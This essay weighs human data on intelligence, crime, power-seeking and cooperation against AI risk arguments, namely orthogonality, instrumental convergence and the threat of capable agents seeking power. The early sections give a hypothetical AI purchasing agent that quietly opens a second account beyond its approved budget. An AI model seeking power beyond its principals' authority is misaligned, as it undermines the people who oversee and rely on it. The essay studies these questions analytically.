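# What human data shows about intelligence, cooperation and power-seeking

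## The question and its terms

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. A long-running dispute in the field is whether greater intelligence by itself makes a system behave better, worse, or no differently. Evidence about AI agents is recent and changes with each generation of models, so several writers have turned to evidence about humans, the intelligent agents that science has studied longest.

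Their basic argument starts from human data. People who score higher on intelligence tests commit fewer crimes, on average, than people who score lower. They also cooperate more in some experimental games, and they do not seem to want power more. If more intelligent people behave better on some measures and no worse on others, more intelligent machines may do the same, and the fear that a very capable AI agent would try to take control from its makers begins to look exaggerated.

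Much of the answer depends on how we define the terms. In this argument, "intelligence" means a test score for humans and an ability to reach goals for machines. "Behaving well" covers everything from not shoplifting to not overthrowing a government.

### Intelligence, goals and power

When many people take a varied set of mental tests (vocabulary, memory, puzzles with shapes), those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call whatever the tests measure in common "general intelligence", or g. Researchers can't observe g directly, so they estimate it from test scores, which they report as "cognitive ability" or "IQ". The standard deviation (SD), the usual unit for the spread of scores in a population, is 15 points on most IQ scales. A correlation, written r, measures how closely such scores go together with something else, such as donations to charity. It runs from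 -1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1.

Writers on AI mostly use "intelligence" to mean something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which introduced two of the central ideas in this dispute, uses it for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The two notions overlap, since planning well is part of doing well on many tests, but a person can have a very high IQ and be bad at getting what he wants. Also, g summarises differences among people, while a single agent could be skilled at reaching goals with no population to compare it with.

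Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about this second kind of intelligence. He argues that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. For example, a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal they chose.

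The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong reading. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes them by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The weak reading is only that some possible agent would make paperclips without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The strong reading adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself, and that designing it involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. Even the strong reading doesn't settle which agents people will want to build or will build by accident.

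Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful: staying in existence, keeping their goals from being altered, reasoning better, having better technology, and owning more resources. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of these are forms of power. Power-seeking is trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from control. For an AI agent, the term covers only what goes beyond the authority given by its principals, the people or organisations it acts for. A purchasing agent is not seeking power when it spends its approved budget, but it is when it quietly opens a second account.

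### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three different claims as one.

The possibility claim is that an agent with high intelligence and harmful goals can exist. The independence claim is that intelligence and good conduct are uncorrelated, so knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help predict how well it will behave. The default claim is that capable AI agents will usually seek power unless someone prevents it.

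Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes only the possibility claim. The name can lead readers to take it as a claim of independence, because statisticians also call uncorrelated variables "orthogonal". Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, complained that the thesis is true but useless on one interpretation and useful but implausible on another, and that people who use it may not notice when they switch between the two. *The Obliqueness Thesis* attributes the confusion to the words "could in principle", since every pairing of intelligence and goal might exist in the mathematical sense while some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, similarly note that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment in practice.

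Human correlations cannot refute the possibility claim, because a single clever agent with bad goals would prove it and an average cannot rule out such an agent. Suppose that cognitive ability and some measure of good conduct correlate at r = 0.2 and that both follow a bell curve. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, would then score on average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on conduct, but about a third of them would behave worse than the average person. People who are both clever and badly behaved would be hard to find only if the correlation were very close to 1, and nobody reports one that high.

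Some philosophers reject the possibility claim on other grounds. They hold that moral truths are facts which a clever enough mind would discover, and that anyone who fully grasped them would feel moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that even if this is right, an agent might be superb at planning and prediction but lack whatever further faculty such understanding takes. More recently, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic, because in living organisms knowledge and values evolved together in the service of survival and growth. That is a good reason to expect some link between intelligence and values in animals and people, but a weaker reason to expect the same link in a system with a different history, and it does not show that unusual combinations of the two are impossible.

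The human data bear directly on the independence claim, but only for humans, because a correlation describes the population in which it was measured. Bostrom argued that all human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster among possible minds. His example was the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but whose brains an observer might be unable to tell apart. A trend inside the cluster may reflect things that nearly everyone in it shares, such as a childhood among other people or the prospect of prison, so it need not hold outside. The relation across AI models has to be measured separately, and researchers have begun to do so. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable deployed systems agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and little to intelligence itself.

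The default claim requires still more premises. Tarsney sets out what must be true for instrumental convergence to lead to catastrophe. First, power must be useful for most final goals. Second, developers must find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. This premise rests on the orthogonality thesis and on the difficulty of giving an agent the values one intends. Third, an agent with superhuman abilities that valued power must be dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Tarsney defends only part of the first premise, finding an element of truth in it but perhaps limited predictive use, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

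Human evidence can bear on one link in this chain, Bostrom's claim that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them. Taken alone, that claim implies that cleverer people pursue power more than others do. If they do not, something in human life offsets the effect. Perhaps they want things that power does not bring, or perhaps seeking power is not worth the risk for them. Bostrom conceded that agents may not find it worthwhile to gather resources when they compete with others of similar strength. Almost all humans have been in that position, but an AI agent much stronger than its rivals might not be. To apply the human result to AI agents, we would need to know what restrains clever people and have some reason to think it would also restrain AI agents, including those more capable than any person.

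### Wanting power, getting it and using it

"Power-hungry" describes a desire, but the worry about AI is about outcomes. Those depend on whether an agent wants power, whether it could get power regardless of what it wants, and whether it would use that power harmfully or well. Psychologists and economists have gathered separate data on each.

Researchers study the desire for power with questionnaires about motives and with measures of the dark triad, three socially harmful traits that psychologists often study together: Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others), narcissism and psychopathy. Research on getting power covers income, who reaches office, and leadership emergence, which means coming to be seen or chosen as a leader, as distinct from leading well. Research on using power covers how people behave once they are in charge. Findings about one of these can't substitute for findings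 about the others. For example, clever people might want power no more than anyone else and still end up with more of it because other people give it to them.

The best-known appeals to human data each rely on one of these steps. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is about wanting power. It argues that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, and that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In an interview with LeCun, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo put the opposing case to him, that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel, is about getting power, and argues that power in human societies comes from authority and trust more than from intelligence. Scott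 Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* comes closest to asking how people use power. It argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their means, and Aaronson therefore rejects orthogonality in practice, though he accepts that it is possible in principle. Bostrom, who is among the worried, observed that people usually pursue resources far beyond their basic needs, but he attributed much of this to status and other social concerns that a machine might not share.

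Perrigo's brief reply to LeCun deserves more attention. Even if the wish for power had no correlation with intelligence, some clever people would have it, and they would be more likely to win high positions than clever people who did not care. LeCun could therefore be right about the average, and the people at the top could still be unrepresentative of it.

AI researchers draw a similar distinction between capability and propensity. Capability is how well a model performs on tasks, which they usually measure with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. Propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do, given the chance. Capability is closer to getting and propensity is closer to wanting, but the comparison is rough because a model can show a propensity without having anything that should be called desire.

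### Whether people expect cleverer machines to be more moral

People seem to readily assume that an intelligent agent is also good. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies (they fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance) with a stated total of 3,895 participants. In most of the studies, participants read a description of an agent's intelligence, with nothing about its values, and then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be.

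In four pilot studies, participants who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral. The main studies added a human for comparison, with a man named Tom and an AI named OmegaAI. In one of them, 739 people read about an agent that was low in either intelligence or morality. They then read that a breakthrough had dramatically raised that trait, through a pill for Tom or an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. When the trait was intelligence, ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of OmegaAI's morality rose by about 0.9 points more than Tom's.

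Participants might take "moral" to mean only "well informed about morality", which a cleverer machine could well be, so Myers and Everett split the idea in two. Moral competence covered knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgements, while moral motivation covered caring about harm, fairness and helping others. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The gain in intelligence raised expected competence most, but it also raised expected motivation, especially for the machine. The effect size for motivation (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) was 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the machine rose by a similar amount, 1.05, while trust in Tom did not reliably change.

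In the last study, 365 participants judged directly how much a leap in intelligence would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to rise by nearly the same amount in both agents, so the extra credit the machine received elsewhere does not appear with every way of asking. They also expected both agents to become more trustworthy and more dangerous, which suggests that people who credit an intelligent machine with good motives may still fear it. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence raised perceived danger, lowered it or left it unchanged, depending on the design.

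Learning that an agent had become more moral raised its intelligence ratings more than learning that it had become cleverer raised its morality ratings. A halo effect, the general tendency to rate anything impressive as good in every way, therefore does not explain all of these results. Nearly all the ratings came from British participants recruited online, and they were based on short written descriptions, so they may not predict how people treat a system they use every day.

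Opinions of this kind suggest why people readily accept the argument from clever people, though they are not evidence about how machines behave. Myers and Everett worry that the inference may be roughly right about current systems, but for the wrong reason. If these systems behave well because of safety training and people credit their intelligence instead, people may see less need to pay for the training.

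## Reading a correlation between intelligence and conduct

Most of what researchers know about the conduct of intelligent people comes from correlations, and most of those are small. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) reports a typical correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, based on 151 pooled samples. Presentation can easily make a correlation of this size look like almost nothing or like a strict rule.

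### Size

*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) argues that squaring a correlation, a common way to judge its size, is misleading. Squaring the 0.21 correlation between intelligence and leadership gives 0.044, so intelligence "explains" about 4% of the variance in leadership (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Writers who want to dismiss a finding often quote it this way. The paper illustrates the problem with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its result correlates about twice as strongly with the winnings (0.89 versus 0.45). Squaring turns these correlations into 80% and 20%, as if the dime mattered four times as much.

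A more natural question is how often the cleverer of two random people also scores higher on the other measure. If both measures follow bell curves, the answer is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This formula goes back to *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994). For r = 0.21, it gives 0.5 + 0.212/3.142, or about 57%. *CL* (Wuensch, 2015) gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40 in a classic data set, so the taller of two fathers has the taller son about 63% of the time.

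A correlation of 0.21 is ordinary in psychology. Funder and Ozer cite a review of 708 pooled correlations in which the average was 0.19, and they put the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose at 0.11. They argue that small effects can matter a lot when they add up over many events. An employer who hires thousands of people may profit from a correlation of 0.21, but someone who used it to pick the better-behaved of two strangers would be wrong 43 times in 100. A developer deciding whether to trust one very capable agent is closer to the position of the person choosing between strangers.

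### Noisy measures and narrow samples

Random measurement error makes a correlation look smaller than it is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people rather than accidents such as a bad night's sleep before the test. On average, a study will show the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, intelligence and honesty might truly correlate at 0.30. If the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of honesty is a single choice in an experiment, with a reliability of 0.5, the study will show about 0.30 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.20.

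Conduct is often the noisier of the two measures, because a single act is weak evidence of a person's habits. *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tracked people's everyday prosocial behaviour (action that benefits others at some cost to oneself) for 14 days. The same people played three experimental games on seven occasions. Their behaviour in the games correlated weakly with single acts outside the laboratory, but substantially more strongly with many acts combined.

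Range restriction usually works in the same direction. If a study recruits only university students, whose IQs vary less than the public's, there is less difference in intelligence for any difference in conduct to follow. The standard correction is

r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the sample, u is the population's SD divided by the sample's, and r' is the estimate for the population. If IQs in the sample have an SD of 11.5 instead of 15, u is about 1.3. A correlation of 0.21 then becomes 0.273 / √(1 + 0.0441 × 0.69), which is 0.27. Judge and colleagues also report 0.27 for leadership after correcting for range restriction.

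The formula needs a sound value of u, and researchers often have to guess one. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that meta-analysts had been taking large values of u from firms that selected on the test and applying them to studies of firms that had not, which made the corrections too large. When a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the SD of test scores among its recruits is only 0.60 of the applicants' SD, so u is 1.67. When it hires on something else that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the ratio generally stays at 0.90 or above, and the correction should rarely exceed 10%. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.31, compared with 0.51 in the standard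 summary from 1998.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new estimates are basically uncorrected. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett and his co-authors support correcting wherever the necessary information exists, and argue that omitting the correction elsewhere usually leads to only a modest underestimate. Where a study reports both corrected and uncorrected figures, the gap between them shows how much the result depends on u.

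A correction can also increase the error if the sample was selected partly on conduct. For example, suppose intelligence and honesty are unrelated in a population, and an employer adds the two scores with equal weight and hires the top half. Among the recruits the correlation is about −0.47, because anyone who scored low on one trait needed a high score on the other to be hired. A study of this firm's staff would wrongly suggest that more intelligent people are less honest, and the formula above would exaggerate the error.

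### What sibling comparisons remove

Even a perfectly measured correlation may come from a confounder, a third factor that affects both measures. Patient, well-educated parents in a safe neighbourhood may raise children who score well on tests and stay out of trouble, without either result causing the other. Researchers can adjust for family features they have measured, such as income. Comparing siblings also controls for unmeasured features that they share. If the higher-scoring of two brothers still tends to behave better, nothing the brothers fully shared can explain the difference. Identical twins also share their inherited genes, so comparing them removes genetic confounding.

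Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, applied this method to Swedish military tests and court records, which included 119,195 pairs of full brothers. When they treated the brothers as separate individuals, the coefficient linking ability to a conviction for violence was −0.19, meaning that men with higher ability had fewer convictions. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size changed it only to −0.18. Comparing each man with his brother weakened it to −0.10.

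When brothers are compared, the coefficient shrinks by nearly half, from −0.19 to −0.10. Measurement error explains part of that drop, so not all of it is due to family background. Suppose the test had a reliability of 0.8, so that 0.20 of the variance in scores was error. The brothers' scores correlated at 0.49, and comparing brothers removes that shared 0.49 of the variance. None of it is error, because brothers do not share random errors. The remaining 0.51 contains all 0.20 of the error and 0.31 of real differences, so the reliability of the comparison is 0.31/0.51, or 0.61. Without any confounding, the coefficient would shrink from −0.19 to −0.19 × 0.61/0.80, or about −0.14. The actual result of −0.10 is weaker than that. Frisell and colleagues concluded that background shared by brothers explains part of the relation but that most of it remains.

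Researchers who ignore measurement error can easily find family confounding that isn't there. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated families in which a trait caused an outcome and shared background played no part. With 2,000 sibling pairs, a reliability of 0.7 and a sibling correlation of 0.4, about 90% of the simulated studies showed signs of family confounding that were significant at the 5% level. The problem is worse with identical twins because they are so alike. If their scores correlate at 0.8, then even on a test with an excellent reliability of 0.9, half of the variance in the differences between twins is error. A small twin study that finds no effect of intelligence is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

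Sibling comparisons also do not control for factors that differ between siblings. One brother may have had a head injury or different friends, and ordinary siblings share only about half of the genetic variation. Frisell and colleagues explain that brothers with very different scores are unusual, and whatever pushed their scores apart may have affected their conduct directly. The comparison reduces confounding only from factors on which brothers are more alike than they are in ability. Brothers may be about as alike in impulsivity as in ability, in which case the comparison would not reduce confounding from impulsivity. Factors on which brothers are less alike than in ability can distort the result more than they would in a comparison of strangers. Siblings also influence each other, and *Moving beyond risk ratios in sibling analysis* warns that these biases can push an estimate towards zero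 or away from it.

### How researchers recorded the conduct

Random error weakens a correlation, but error that depends on intelligence can create one. Suppose that 10% of people in each half of the IQ range commit a crime, and that police catch five in ten offenders from the lower half but only three in ten from the upper half. Official records will show crime rates of 5% and 3%, even though both groups offend at the same rate. Frisell and colleagues think differences in who gets caught and convicted probably explain part of their result.

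Self-reports include acts that never reached court, but they depend on honesty and memory, and more intelligent respondents may be quicker to see which answers look good. Ratings by other people are subject to the halo effect. Judge and colleagues found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests.

In a laboratory game, the researcher sees the choice directly, and real money can depend on it, but splitting a small sum with a stranger may not resemble anything people do elsewhere. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) call this question largely unresolved. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, of which 34 linked the games to life outside the laboratory, from charity and taxation to gossip and the choice of tattoos. They found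 that experimental economists share a fairly stable view of what the games represent, but argue that researchers have lacked clear guidance on which outside behaviour each game should predict. Without that guidance, a researcher can easily dismiss a failed comparison as inappropriate and find an analogy to justify a successful one.

A correlation is more credible when it appears in several kinds of record, because each kind has its own weakness. For example, lower cognitive ability is associated with more crime in both self-reports and official records, so differences in who gets caught are unlikely to fully explain the correlation.

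### The shape of the relation

A correlation measures how closely the data fit a straight line, so it can miss a relation of another shape. Suppose average honesty is 4 points at IQ 85, 6 points at IQ 100 and 4 points at IQ 115, with equal numbers of people in each group. The correlation is zero, although intelligence and honesty are related.

A fitted line is also a poor guide outside the range of the data. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130, and a line fitted there gives no reliable information about an agent far above that range. In the Swedish data, for example, 6.6% of the full brothers had a conviction for violence, and the average scores of the men with and without convictions imply a straight line that falls by about 4 percentage points for each SD of ability. The line reaches zero near IQ 124, which would mean that nobody in the top 5% or so is ever convicted. At 20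 SD above the mean, an IQ of 400, it predicts that about minus 75% of people will have a conviction.

Frisell and colleagues avoided a negative rate by fitting a curve that cannot fall below zero. At 20 SD, the curve gives a conviction rate of less than one in a billion billion. That rate is possible, but it is no better supported than the negative one. The curve already predicted slightly too many convictions at both ends of the range of Swedish scores, and there are no data beyond that range to correct it.

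The IQ scale ends well before 400, because it ranks people against one another. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the smartest of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. It is unclear what a higher score would mean for a person, and what "intelligence" means for an AI model is a separate problem. If smarter people were found to seek slightly more power, extrapolating that trend to a superhuman agent would be no better justified than extrapolating a trend towards good conduct.

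## Cooperation in repeated games

The best evidence that intelligent people cooperate more comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R (the reward), and if both defect, each receives P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

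The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos have run a series of experiments with the following payoffs, in units that they later exchanged for cash:

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 (R) | 12 (S) |
| Defect | 50 (T) | 25 (P) |

In a one-shot game, where the players meet only once, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 50 instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 25, when both could have had 48 by cooperating. In a repeated game, the players meet again and can respond to earlier choices, so a player who defects may lose more later than they gain now.

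### When cooperation pays

Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ (delta). Suppose also that both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. Each player then expects to earn R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in that round and P in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good if

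R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/25, or 0.08. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 units in that round but gives up 23 units in every later round, so an 8% chance of another round is enough to keep two selfish players cooperating.

This calculation assumes that each player is sure the other is using grim trigger. If the partner in fact always defects, a player who opens with cooperation loses P − S in the first round. A stricter test, called risk dominance, asks whether grim trigger would still pay if the partner were equally likely to use it or to always defect. Adding up what each strategy earns against the two kinds of partner gives the condition

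R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)

For these payoffs the threshold is 15/38, or 0.39.

Proto and his co-authors used continuation probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, which give games of four and two rounds on average. Both values pass both tests, but at 0.75 a player can be much less sure that the partner will cooperate and still do better by cooperating. At 0.75, a player facing grim trigger expects 192 units from cooperating and 125 from defecting, a difference of 67. Against a partner who always defects, grim trigger earns 13 units less than defecting. Grim trigger therefore earns more on average than always defecting if at least 13 in 80 partners use it, or 16%. At 0.5, the possible gain drops to 21 while the possible loss stays at 13, so at least 38% of partners must use it.

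Passing these tests does not mean that players will cooperate. A player gains nothing by cooperating if everyone else always defects, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium (a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone). Selfish players can end up either cooperating or permanently defecting, and the experiments examine whether intelligence affects which they do.

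### Sorting players by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) invited University of Warwick students to the laboratory on two days. On the first day, the students took a Raven test, which asks people to complete visual patterns of increasing difficulty and is often used to estimate g. On the second day, students with scores above the median played in one session and the rest played in another. They played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 45 minutes with δ at 0.75, and the computer randomly assigned them a new anonymous partner after each game. None of the students in the main sessions knew how the researchers had formed the groups. When the researchers later asked roughly 100 of them how they thought it had been done, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

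The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates over the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones.

Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Defecting then earns 2 extra units but puts all later rounds at risk, and it would not have been the best choice under any of the strategies that the researchers identified. Lower-scoring players still did it more often. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule correctly but fail to apply it at the right moment. A single lapse has a small effect, but partners retaliate, and the losses become large over dozens of rounds. Higher-scoring players punished partners who defected at least as reliably as lower-scoring players did,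 and perhaps more so.

The same study included three other games to test this explanation. In a "stag hunt", both players do best by choosing the cooperative option, and neither gains by abandoning it. Both kinds of group soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. In a "battle of the sexes", the players must make matching choices to earn anything, but each prefers a different match. The groups matched about equally often, although higher-scoring players were better at taking turns to get the larger payoff. In the third game, a player could gain 4 units by breaking a compromise, and the gap between the groups reappeared. Intelligence therefore affected cooperation most when players had to resist a small immediate gain to protect a larger later one.

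Intelligence made less difference in the prisoner's dilemma when δ was only 0.5. In the lower-scoring sessions, cooperation fell from about 50% to very low levels. It also fell or stayed roughly flat in three of the four higher-scoring sessions, and rose in the other. Proto and colleagues treat that session as an anomaly, and without it the difference between the groups disappears. That is a lot to exclude when there are only four sessions. Still, cooperation failed to build up in three higher-scoring sessions even though δ was above both thresholds, so high intelligence was clearly not enough to produce it.

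The researchers also estimated which strategies people were using by the end. At a δ of 0.5, about 77% of play in the lower-scoring groups fitted a strategy of always defecting. This was the most profitable strategy, because the share of cooperative partners was below the 38% calculated above. At 0.75, about 44% of their play still fitted constant defection, but there it was a mistake, because a cooperative strategy such as grim trigger would have earned 28% more.

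Personality had much less effect than intelligence on how much groups eventually cooperated. In further sessions, Proto and colleagues sorted students by agreeableness (being trusting and considerate) or by conscientiousness (being careful, orderly and self-disciplined). The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in first rounds, but most of this lead disappeared as the sessions went on. The more conscientious groups cooperated less. The researchers traced this to cautiousness, one part of the trait, since a cautious player avoids the risk of cooperating with a defector. In the published paper, they describe both effects as transitory.

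The researchers assigned students to groups, but they could not assign intelligence. The groups were similar on the other characteristics measured, such as personality, but students with high Raven scores may still have differed in unmeasured ways, such as family background. All of the participants were university students, so the results provide little evidence about people with very low scores.

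### Mixed groups and visible scores

People outside the laboratory rarely meet only others of similar intelligence. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) therefore compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed groups. The 214 participants in Heidelberg played with the same payoffs and a δ of 0.75. IQs ranged from 76 to 106 among the lower-scoring players and from 102 to 127 among the higher-scoring players.

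Compared with players in mixed sessions during the first 20 games, players in the higher-scoring sessions cooperated about 10% more often and earned about 2.5 units more, while players in the lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often and earned about 5.6 units less. After that, the mixed sessions caught up with the higher-scoring ones, while the lower-scoring sessions stayed behind. Mixing therefore helped the lower-scoring players more than it hurt the higher-scoring players, and it raised average earnings. Part of the reason is that players learned from their partners. Those whose recent partners had opened with cooperation were more likely to open with it themselves.

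After a partner defected on them, the higher-scoring players were also less likely to cooperate in the next round in mixed sessions than in sessions with only higher-scoring players.

Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players choose a strategy but sometimes carry it out wrongly. A player can lose track of what has happened and what the strategy now requires, or pick the wrong action. Both kinds of error were more common among players with lower IQs. Such errors are damaging for strategies that depend on the partner's behaviour. For example, if each of two grim-trigger players has a 2% chance of slipping in any round, they have an 85% chance of playing four rounds without a slip. If each has a 10% chance of slipping, that falls to 43%. Error rates of 2% and 10% are both within the range of average error rates in the experiment.

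As errors become more frequent, cooperative strategies lose much of their advantage while always defecting loses little, so the model predicts that players will move towards harsher strategies. The data fit this prediction. In the lower-scoring sessions, the share of players who always defected started at just over 40% and levelled off at just over 20%, while in the higher-scoring and mixed sessions nearly everyone ended up with grim trigger or tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). Players seem to react to the source of errors as well as their frequency. Proto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players knew that the experimenters were introducing random errors. Those players became more forgiving, perhaps because punishing a partner could not prevent the next error.

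In all the main sessions described so far, players had no direct information about their partners' intelligence. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) gave players this information in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. In the prisoner's dilemma part of the study, 100 participants took the Raven test and then played in mixed groups. In half of the design, the screen showed each player their own score and their partner's approximate score, and in the other half that part of the screen was blank.

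Disclosure reduced cooperation in first rounds by about 12 percentage points. The drop was clearest among players who could see that they had outscored their partner, and it grew with the gap in scores. The evidence for the lower scorers was mixed. They cooperated slightly less often in first rounds, but Lambrecht and colleagues estimate that they used some cooperative strategies more. They earned about 2.3 units less in first rounds because their partners cooperated less, while the higher scorers' earnings did not reliably change.

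The higher scorers appear to have distrusted the other player's competence. In a battle of the sexes game with 170 other participants, higher scorers also used the information to press for their preferred outcome, choosing it about 6 percentage points more often. They stopped pressing when the researchers made the two matching outcomes more unequal, possibly because they expected more resistance. The disclosure treatment told people their own scores as well as their partners', so it does not isolate the effect of knowing a partner's score. However, players in two early sessions of the 2019 study learned their own score and the session's average, and cooperated about as much as other players.

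These results complicate the idea that intelligent agents will cooperate. The same players cooperated readily with partners they expected to understand the game, but were more cautious with those they expected to misunderstand it.

### Individuals, pairs and campuses

*Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Garett Jones, 2008), which first drew attention to the behaviour of intelligent groups, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, a university admissions test.

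Jones compared campuses, which differ in many ways. Students at a selective university may be richer, more used to experiments or more likely to know one another, and the experiments also differed from place to place. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos call Jones's evidence "very indirect" for this reason in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an early version of their 2019 paper, although they find it broadly consistent with their own results. Their experiment is a better test because every group played under the same rules at the same university.

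Jones later helped test the idea in a single laboratory. In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) had students at George Mason University play ten rounds with the same partner. In each round, both players earned $1 if they both cooperated and 25 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.50 and the cooperator earned nothing.

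A pair's average Raven score predicted how often both players cooperated in the same round, but an individual's score did not reliably predict how often that person cooperated. Both players cooperated in 22% of rounds overall, and the estimates imply about 32% for two players who are both one standard deviation above the mean. Higher-scoring players were no more likely to cooperate in the first round. When both players had cooperated in that round, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second, although this result rests on only 51 choices. It matches the Warwick sessions, where intelligence helped people sustain cooperation more than start it.

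Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that the link between intelligence and cooperation may emerge at the level of the pair, but their data don't settle this. With 83 pairs, the 10-point increase in joint cooperation has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The estimate for individuals was an increase of 2.6 points, with a margin of about 5. The two estimates also measure different outcomes, so the fact that only the first is statistically significant is weaker evidence for a pair-level link than it sounds.

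A group's average could still matter more than one person's score, because cooperation in this game lasts only while both players keep it up. Suppose each player has an 80% chance of cooperating after a cooperative round. The chance that both will do so is 64%, and the chance that they keep it up for four rounds is about 17%. The four-round figure rises to 27% if one player improves to 90%, and to 43% if both do. A study that uses only one player's score captures only part of this improvement, and the partner's score adds noise.

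People also carry what they learn from one partner to the next, so a reliable player can raise cooperation among people he never meets. As a rough measure of the group's influence, Proto and colleagues estimate in their 2019 study that being in a lower-scoring session reduced a player's earnings by about 3 units a round, compared with a player of the same intelligence in a session that was not sorted by score. A clever person in a group that mostly defects will earn less than an average person in a group that mostly cooperates, and may learn to defect as well.

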